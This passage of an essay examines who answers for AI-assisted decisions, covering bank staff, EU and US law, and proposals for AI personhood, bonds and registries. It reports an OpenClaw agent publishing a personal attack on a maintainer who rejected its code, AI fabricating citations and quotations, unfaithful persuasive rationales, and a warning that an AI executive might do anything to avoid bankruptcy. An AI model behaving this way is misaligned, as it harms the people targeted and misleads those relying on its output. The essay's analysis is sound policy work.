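So far, the problem for some bank staff is too little explanation. *From Tool to Agent* reports interviews with 16 American workers, each lasting about an hour and a half. It calls the five finance workers, who had to explain a system's loan decisions to customers, "explainers-of-record". One banker said of refused customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer saw the system approve one customer and refuse the customer's friend in a very similar situation, and could only say, "I don't know man, I'm sorry."

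These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including which changes would lead to a different result. The bankers couldn't answer for the decisions because they lacked information, which supports Baum and colleagues. But they also lacked power. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, and they had little opportunity to add it or change the outcome. *From Tool to Agent* calls this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes the AI has partly or fully decided.

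A fluent explanation would fix only the lack of information, and only if it was true. It would give the loan officer something better to say than "I'm sorry" and make the conversation easier for both sides. But at present the customer can see that nobody at the desk knows the reason, and may take the complaint further. A plausible paragraph about credit history might persuade the customer to drop it.

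Workers in management roles could depart from what the AI recommended, but they had to justify it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation was there, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a researcher's post about a case study of the reoffending-risk tool COMPAS, describes the same pressure on judges. A judge who follows a high risk score has a scientific-looking justification, while one who departs from it personally bears the burden of proof. The post calls explanations of the score "accountability washing" when they turn uncertainty into something an institution can defend. The underlying paper warns that language models may make this worse with persuasive but unfaithful rationales.

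An officer who agrees with the AI can use its letter, but if she disagrees she has to write her own, probably in the two minutes she has for the file. The tribunal would learn more about the decision from her own reasons, because she had to work for them, but those are the ones her manager will question. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. And most of the workers used systems that issued scores, schedules or verdicts, so the study is better evidence of the demand for explanations than of the effects of fluent ones.

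### When finished work hides how people made it

The worked example's point about letters also applies to other kinds of work. Employers usually assume that if a report is good enough, somebody has put adequate thought into it. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) argue that AI weakens this inference, because the same report can now come from very different amounts of effort and judgement. They analysed 1,250 short interviews in which an Anthropic AI system asked people about using AI at work. They looked for five things that AI can hide: whose voice a text expresses, whether the worker can stand behind it, whether the worker was unsure, whether they were paying attention, and how much effort they made.

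Of these, workers were most careful about being able to stand behind their work. This was the only category in which more people tried to prevent the problem than allowed it, by about 1.4 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 among scientists. One scientist checked every reference because about half the time the AI supplied quotations that didn't exist. In contrast, workers created or allowed the concealment in 93% of cases involving uncertainty and 82% of those involving effort. One medical student asked an AI questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor, then presented the case with more confidence, so the senior doctor lost the chance to notice what the student didn't know.

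Van Nuenen and colleagues also examined how people justified themselves in 207 cases. Accountability came up in 94% of the accounts from people who avoided hiding something, but in only 21% of those from people who hid it. Those who hid something were more likely to cite a gain in efficiency, if they justified themselves at all. One worker had AI do an entire database design, and colleagues now come to that worker for expertise. They inferred from the good result that the worker had the knowledge, which would have been reasonable before AI.

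Some people do change how they interpret finished work. The owner of a small handyman business realised that the firm's graphic designer was simply using AI. The owner began writing instructions as if for the AI itself and thought about cutting out "the middleman". The owner didn't confront the designer, so she had no chance to dispute this new estimate of her contribution, which may have been right. A worker who does add judgement could lose credit in the same way, because the finished design looks the same either way.

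The interviews record what people told an AI rather than what they did at work, though some may have been franker with it than with a manager. An AI model also did most of the sorting. It agreed fairly well with two human coders overall but poorly on whether workers could stand behind their work, the category closest to answerability. Agreement on that category was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human coders used a somewhat broader definition, so the model may have missed cases.

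### What happens to each of the four gaps

Better explanations have different effects on the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Baum and colleagues say the gap they hope to close is the culpability gap, and a faithful explanation can narrow it. If the letter told the officer that missed appointments had counted against the man and she signed anyway, she would deserve some blame. If the letter was unfaithful, she has an excuse. Blame should then pass to the managers who chose the system without testing it, but the letter helps them too, because they can show that an officer received written reasons and approved them. The gap then appears closed to anyone reading the file. Medsker and Virmani warn that required review steps often work as "liability shields" of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* adds that the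 record shows a human approval but not whether the reviewer had any other practical choice.

Better explanations could help most with the moral accountability gap. If the warehouse worker learns that the appointments mattered, he can reply that the hospital cancelled them. If he instead gets a convincing letter about seated work, he will spend his appeal collecting evidence about chairs and back pain, and may never find out what he needed to contest. Even a true explanation might not be enough. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Hidden Risks* that AI can damage people's ability to make sense of what has happened to them, and that this harm would persist even if every AI system were fully transparent. The worker may know exactly how a computer weighed his appointments and still want to hear from somebody who considered his situation.

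Explanations narrow the public accountability gap only a little. The tribunal gets a clear argument to test against the rules, which is better than a bare refusal. But it still can't reach the contractor's staff, and a well-argued letter gives it less reason to try. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when people obscure their own responsibility by letting a technology act and allowing it to deter others from demanding an account. An agency could do this with a system that gives long explanations, perhaps more easily than with one that gives none. There is little evidence on how well such forums work in practice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on AI in nursing, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

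A letter about one man leaves the active responsibility gap open, because it doesn't give anyone the job of testing the system for the effect of missed appointments. It may make the omission harder to notice if managers take readable letters as a sign that the system is working and officers read them instead of the file. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with AI agents, found that some relied on the final output, especially when they were short of time or the stakes seemed low. It concludes that final approval isn't enough for meaningful responsibility, because people can keep the formal duty without the understanding they need to carry it out. To close the gap, an agency has to name someone to run the test and give that person access to the system and the authority to stop it.

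## What do laws and professions require of the person who signs?

Many laws and professional rules already place duties on the people who sign decisions. A rule can require a person to be present, which a benefits officer satisfies by signing. It can require her to understand the recommendation well enough to judge it. Or it can make somebody liable when a refusal turns out to be wrong, whether or not anyone understood it. Lawmakers often write as if a person who is present will also understand the recommendation.

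### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company that supplies such a system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must enable the people assigned to oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

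These provisions come closer to requiring understanding than most rules do, but they regulate the product. A supplier might meet the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning and a training course, and the officer could be aware of the bias and still read only the letter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on suppliers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. For instance, the agency decides that an officer gets two minutes per file. They question whether the Act should merely require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk directly.

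Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator can check an officer's training record and job description, but would find it much harder to tell whether she understood the warehouse worker's case.

The Act's strictest requirement for human involvement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate.

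None of these duties binds the benefits agency yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and the other uses on the Act's main high-risk list, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

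### What Europeans can demand to know

Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws that include safeguards. Read literally, the article requires only that a person be involved, so an agency could avoid it by having an officer sign.

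The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision. The warehouse worker is in a similar position between the officer and the agency's contractor.

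The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An officer who approves nearly every recommendation might therefore be signing automated decisions, or she might be properly checking a system that is usually right. A court would need other evidence to tell which, such as how long she spends on each file.

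In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to disclose them to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

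This requires the explanation to be faithful. If missed appointments had led to the refusal, a letter about seated work would fall short, however well argued. The court's suggestion also resembles the test researchers use, in which they change one fact to see whether the decision changes. But the right applies only to automated decisions, so if the officer really did review the file, the man would have no claim to this explanation under the GDPR.

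The AI Act partly fills that gap. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. The agency must explain what role the AI played and give the "main elements" of the decision. It could argue that seated work was the main element, because the officer refused the claim on that ground. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The man can't effectively challenge the refusal if the letter leaves out his appointments.

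It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives its original date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, this means people can already use it. However, one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an agency could argue that it will have no high-risk system until December 2027. A court may have to decide.

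### The reasons American agencies must give

American law deals more directly with whether an official's reasons are genuine. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions by federal agencies, and courts have taken this to mean that agencies must explain themselves. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the law makes agencies keep records and give reasons because governments need expert agencies, but outsiders struggle to follow expert decisions.

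The leading case on false reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had begun pursuing the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights were involved. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff approached two other parts of the government first. Ross then persuaded the Justice Department to request the question, and Commerce staff helped with the department's letter.

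The Court accepted that a reasonable official could have chosen to ask the question. It still sent the decision back, because the only reason Ross gave seemed made up: "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. An agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones. Courts normally review only the agency's explanation and official record, and look into officials' thinking only after strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

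If AI drafted the reasons, an agency's "actual reason" could mean several things. An official who has already decided may ask an AI for a respectable rationale, as in Ross's case, but with the AI doing the policy director's job. An official with no prior view may instead read the AI's argument and accept it. Her stated reason is then sincere, though it may differ from whatever produced the AI's recommendation. If she signs without reading, no official had any reason for the decision except that the AI recommended it.

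Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat officials who accept an AI's reasons or don't read them. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) argues that an agency relying on an AI's recommendation also relies on any factor the AI took into account, including those Congress didn't intend the agency to consider. Since agencies can't see everything a model considered, they can't be sure they have obeyed the law. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, read the law as requiring officials to deliberate. They argue that an agency that rubber-stamps an AI's choice fails in that duty and risks a finding that its reasons were contrived. They criticize a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written proposal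 to remove regulations.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect less scrutiny from courts. They think a judge is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the regulation is well reasoned on its face and nothing else looks suspicious. This is probably the better prediction. In the census case, the parties had added more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record, and the Court said that such an extensive record was rare. A man appealing the loss of a disability benefit won't have one. Jones and Ünel also advise agencies to have an AI set out several options with the pros and cons of each, then choose among them. That would correct one weakness in Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, where the agent rarely made the case for the alternative.

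Judge Colleen McMahon came closest to addressing this question in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. A DOGE official had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition and an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Soviet Jewish writers.

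The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and "adopted ChatGPT's rationales wholesale as their own". The officials couldn't point to a single grant they had kept after disagreeing with its answer. She ruled against the government on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. She didn't rely on the rule about reasons, so how it applies to text written by AI remains open. But she treated ChatGPT's sentences as the government's own reasons because officials had asked for them and acted on them, and she didn't need to know how the model had produced them.

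The case also shows that AI can make it easier to prove an official acted for bad reasons. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) observes that such direct evidence of discriminatory motive is extremely rare. It existed here because the prompt and the answers were saved in a spreadsheet. An official with the same aim could word the prompt more carefully.

Courts can deal more easily with reasons that cite sources that don't exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had supported its policy on teenage pregnancy with such citations. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the citations to AI.

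Despite such mistakes, agencies have planned to use AI for much of their writing. The US Transportation Department plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and its general counsel said at a meeting about the plan, "We want good enough," according to notes obtained by ProPublica. A contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns that if AI does the writing, officials may lose the chance to change their minds that comes from writing out a defence.

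### Paying without understanding

An organisation can be liable for what its AI tells people even if nobody there knew what it was saying. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, although another page of the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

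The tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The fault was the company's, and no employee had to have read the answer, let alone understood why the chatbot gave it. This is enough for a customer who wants his money back, but it wouldn't tell the warehouse worker why he lost his benefit.

Lawyers have a stricter duty because they sign as individuals. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Courts have relied on this and similar duties to punish lawyers who submitted cases invented by AI. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in New York ended one case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered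 the false citations. Another court referred a lawyer for possible discipline although it only suspected AI use, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

Judges don't always punish everyone who signed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of conduct. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. A judge might also be lenient with an officer who has only two minutes per file.

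These penalties work because a lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists. A lawyer who verifies every citation in an AI-written brief has probably met the duty, even if they could never have constructed the argument they sign. The profession therefore requires its members to check what they sign, which takes some understanding, but it doesn't require the reasoning to be theirs.

Scientific journals go further and restrict who can be an author. After some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author in 2022 and 2023, leading journals ruled this out because AI can't take responsibility for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to make a substantial contribution to the work, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it.

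Requiring an author both to contribute substantially and to be accountable causes trouble if AI does most of the science. The AI can't meet the accountability requirement, and the researcher who approves the paper may not have contributed enough to be an author. Strictly applied, the rules would leave such a paper with no author. In practice the researcher will probably sign, since journals have few ways to find out who had the ideas, and the rule that authors must contribute substantially will weaken into a rule that somebody must accept the blame.

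### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that many oversight rules do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that an official be able to override the algorithm, and others asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People often can't tell an algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones, and they override good ones as well as bad.

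Green objects more broadly that the rules legitimise systems that governments perhaps shouldn't use. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the officer who reviews its output. When the algorithm fails, attention turns to the officer rather than to the people who bought or built it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly says that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

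Green would place the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The benefits agency probably couldn't meet the oversight requirement, because it would have to show that officers with two minutes per file catch mistakes.

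A defender of the present rules can reply that liability gives employers a reason to check even where oversight rules fail. Air Canada, for example, had a reason to test its chatbot whether or not any law required a person to supervise it. Insurers and professional bodies also press employers to check. This is a good reply for mistakes that come to light and cost somebody money.

Liability gives companies only a limited reason to keep human checks. Suppose a company's AI gives customers wrong advice in 2% of cases. One in five of those customers makes a successful claim, and each claim costs the company £5,000. The expected cost is 0.02 × 0.2 × £5,000, or £20 per case. If a human check would catch half of the mistakes, it is worth up to £10 per case to the company. If the AI's explanations become so convincing that only one wronged customer in ten makes a claim, the same check is worth only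 up to £5, even though the advice is wrong just as often.

A benefits agency has even less reason to check, because a wrongful refusal saves it money if nobody appeals. Where the file supports either outcome, liability gives the agency almost no reason to care whether the officer or the AI made the choice, since neither choice is a mistake anyone could sue over. Green's criticism is therefore strongest for public decisions about people who rarely appeal, and weaker for lawyers, because their opponents are paid to find their errors.

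His warning also applies to broader political promises. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants agreement on four points:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
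- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal is mainly about AI companies, and in particular systems that could improve themselves without human direction. It doesn't specify which decisions need a person, what that person must understand, or who is liable when control fails. Burnham called the four points "the start of a conversation" in the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

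Britain already has more specific rules for ordinary decisions. According to a UK Parliament committee transcript, a government department has told Parliament that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as fully automated unless a human was meaningfully involved in taking it. If a British benefits officer spent two minutes on a convincing letter, the courts might have to decide whether that was meaningful involvement.

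## Could an AI system be held to account itself?

Air Canada lost a case in which it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and leading journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. The human role in accountability looks secure if only people can bear responsibility, however much other work AI takes over. But a legislature could pass a law making a chatbot legally responsible for its own actions, and in 2026 Argentina's government proposed something close to this.

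Such a law would produce real accountability only if the party held responsible met certain conditions. People with a complaint must be able to identify that party. It must be able to give reasons and change its conduct, and it must have assets or interests that a penalty can affect. If people want to blame it as well as be paid, it must also be a fitting target for blame. The benefits officer who signed the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim meets all these conditions, though her savings might not cover his arrears. An AI system could meet some of them but not others.

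### Personhood in parts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that societies confer for practical purposes, not as a fact about what something is like inside. They argue that the law can assign these duties and rights separately. An AI could then be subject to penalties without having the right to vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

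Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't defend it, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship did anything wrong. Leibo and colleagues would treat some AI agents the same way. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. A court could seize its money or shut down its software.

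They considered a simpler rule that every AI must have a person or company as its owner or guardian. They think it would fail because owners die or hide, and because an owner who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The argument about control is weak, since a legislature can make owners liable whether or not they were at fault. Missing owners are a real problem, but not a common one in the work that people are forecast to supervise. The warehouse worker, for example, knows which agency refused him. If the agency's system became a legal person, he would have a second party to sue, but the agency might use it to protect itself.

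### A name and a bond

Leibo and colleagues take their financial model from Roman slavery. An owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, for doing business on the owner's behalf, and the owner was liable only up to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that an AI agent must have before it can operate.

Suppose a contractor's agent decides benefit claims by itself and has a bond of £1 million. A wrongful refusal costs a claimant £20,000, so the bond can compensate 50 people, even if the agent has no understanding of money. But if the agent counts missed appointments against everyone, it will make many mistakes. 200 wrongful refusals would cost claimants £4 million, and the bond would cover a quarter of that. If the law also follows the Roman cap, the claimants bear the other £3 million.

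Insurance could cover more, and an insurer that might have to pay the full £4 million would have a reason to test the system before setting a premium. The insurer would then be responsible for the testing that the agency and its developers each left to the other. Like liability in general, though, insurance would only work for mistakes that lead to successful claims.

A bond also has to be tied to an identifiable party, and software is harder to identify than a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, separates "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human who can be sued or prosecuted, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another. Thick identity is difficult to establish when agents can copy themselves, split a task among dozens of copies, or disappear within seconds.

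Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Their summary for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), explains how it would work. The government would record the human owners and issue a digital key that gives an agent access to the company's money and computing power. The agent needs these resources to pursue any goal, and a court could take them away. It therefore has a reason to share access only with other agents it can rely on. The authors expect A-corps whose agents work against each other to run out of resources and close, and the survivors to behave like single, coherent parties that respond to penalties.

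### How companies are held to account

The A-corp borrows from the modern company, a legal invention that has worked for a long time. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, when owners risked everything they had, they were unlikely to invest in a business they couldn't closely control, so most businesses had only a few owners and struggled to raise money for large projects. Lawmakers responded by treating companies as legal persons and limiting what their owners could lose. Companies can own property and be sued because lawmakers found this useful, and lawmakers could decide the same about AI agents.

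But companies have never had to meet every requirement of accountability alone. A 2026 paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. This is true of Hindu idols and rivers as well as companies. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents.

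| What accountability needs | A company | A registered AI agent with a bond |
|---|---|---|
| A party to identify | A registered name and known directors | A registered key, though copies may operate without one |
| Reasons and changed conduct | Staff can testify and change policy | It can produce reasons, and developers can alter it |
| Something to lose | Assets, and its directors' careers and liberty | The bond, and perhaps resources it needs |
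| A fitting target for blame | Disputed for the company, but its officers qualify | No officers, and the system itself probably doesn't qualify |

A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 would test what happens without the officeholders, by allowing AI agents to run companies that have no employees. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company would not need shareholders either, but a human would still be liable for its debts. The company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib like that last rule but object that the bill has no registry of agents, no keys and no disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. A victim might therefore never find out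 which company to sue.

Critics in Argentina had a different worry. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* quotes an engineer who predicted "human gains, social harm and responsibility shifted onto machines." In August 2026, while the bill was in the Senate, the government decided to amend it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies.

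Existing law may already allow something similar. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes a 2014 article in which the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an American limited liability company.

### Penalties for something that can be copied

A penalty may have little effect on even a well-registered agent. The agent might escape it by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas people can't easily change their bodies or their history. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name.

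Suppose an agent can earn £30,000 for its owner by breaking a rule, and the chance of being caught is 10%. If the most anyone can lose is a £100,000 bond, the expected penalty is £10,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. To deter it, the bond would have to exceed £300,000, which is the gain divided by the chance of being caught. Limited liability creates the same problem for ordinary companies, but a director may also lose a career or go to prison, whereas an AI agent can be replaced with a new copy for almost nothing.

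Registration could make copying less useful. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, putting a penalised owner's new agents on probation, and having AI model suppliers check a list of penalised agents before serving anyone. These measures would work best against businesses that want to trade openly, and less well against someone who runs a freely available model on a personal computer and doesn't need a supplier's permission.

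Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on a different constraint, which is that a copy that leaves an A-corp leaves its money behind. That would deter an agent that has lasting goals and needs the money to achieve them. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects that their proposal takes lasting goals for granted. Without them, a penalty may fall on an agent whose goals have changed since the offence. The argument that badly run A-corps will die out is also weaker than it seems, because an A-corp could survive by hiding its offences well.

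An agent that did care about penalties would be dangerous in its own way. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate". Human executives sometimes conceal losses for the same reason, but courts can threaten them with something worse than bankruptcy. There may be no worse penalty for an AI whose only stake is its company.

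None of this matters much to a claimant who only wants compensation. A bond can cover the warehouse worker's back pay without deterring anyone, just as selling a ship pays for the damage it caused.

### When the agent is the only one who answers

A fluent AI that gives an account of itself could also make its owner harder to reach. For example, in February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and accounts under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to its blog and not to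 his version of events. The agent posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use this case to illustrate what they call "constitutive AI unaccountability", an arrangement of people, systems and institutions in which nobody is available who can answer for what happens, so people can't achieve accountability by trying harder within it. They built their framework from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social effects. It has 20 conditions in nine categories, including responsibility spread across suppliers, people with formal responsibility but no authority, and systems too fast for anyone to supervise. They found 17 of these conditions in the OpenClaw case.

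That number overstates how unusual the case was. Three of the conditions are that the AI isn't a legal person, isn't a natural person and can't understand or learn from consequences. On the framework's own assumptions, almost any AI system would meet them. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked the most autonomous publicly documented system. They place the conditions on a scale and think new rules or incentives could resolve most of them, although the word "constitutive" may suggest that these gaps are permanent. At the far end, they put only conditions that no arrangement could change, such as an AI's inability to experience punishment or remorse. For those conditions, they recommend making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where organisations use the system.

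In eight coded passages from the interviews, professionals said that an AI can't be sanctioned, without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The academic papers contained no such passages. One engineering manager said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." A computer science professor gave a better argument, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog," which implies that you would sue the owner instead.

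The comparison with dogs supports liability for owners, but it also shows that society can act against something it doesn't blame. An authority may have a dangerous dog put down to protect the public. Regulators could likewise withdraw a faulty AI system without claiming the system deserved blame.

Courts can sometimes hold the people behind software responsible. PYMNTS describes an American ruling that a blockchain-based organisation could be treated as an ordinary partnership, which removed its limited liability. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a registration system for AI agents that would offer owners limited liability to encourage them to register. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and hold owners directly liable if they abused that protection.

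Businesses haven't settled who should answer for what an AI agent does. In an executive survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, quoted by Informa Connect, 69% agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" would take new ways of managing. The quoted phrase could mean finding ways to penalise the agents or to supervise them better. A manager who takes it literally may look for the fault in the agent and overlook whoever gave it the task.

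### Which parts have to stay human

Blame is the hardest part of accountability to transfer. Sparrow held that only something that can suffer can be punished. Nguyen and colleagues think AI systems lack what moral accountability presupposes, such as an ability to understand or experience consequences. One of their interviewees, an AI strategy adviser, thought punishing a machine was probably pointless if nobody could rehabilitate it. One correction by developers can reach every copy of an AI at once, which is more than an agency can expect from disciplining an officer, but it doesn't require the AI to accept that it did wrong.

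Leibo and colleagues would reply that it matters little in practice whether an AI has the right inner states, as long as penalties improve its conduct. This argument is persuasive for deterrence and repair, but less so for blame. The warehouse worker may want someone to recognise that he was wronged, and the OpenClaw agent's apology shows that an AI's expressions of regret can mean very little. Whether future systems could apologise sincerely is partly a question of fact, and present systems give little reason to think they could.

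The duty to pay rests on convention. A legislature could assign it to a registered agent with a bond, though people would still have to fund the bond or buy the insurance. The duty to explain rests partly on convention and partly on what the AI can do. Law and custom decide whose explanation counts, but an AI can take over the duty properly only if the reasons it gives are its actual reasons and its conduct changes when someone shows they were bad. Both conditions pose technical problems that developers may solve. An AI that met them would answer the tribunal better than an officer who can only repeat the AI's letter.

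Even if blame must stay with people, that requirement protects very few jobs. An agency with 200 benefits officers could replace them all with an AI system and name one director to take the blame for its refusals. The director might deserve the blame, but would not have judged any of the claims.

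## Is deciding what work means something only people can do?

A director who takes the blame for disability claims she never judged could still decide what the benefit is for. An AI could probably also give her a good answer if she asked, even though this kind of meaning-giving can look like the safest human role because there is no score on which an AI could beat a person at it.

### Three things called meaning

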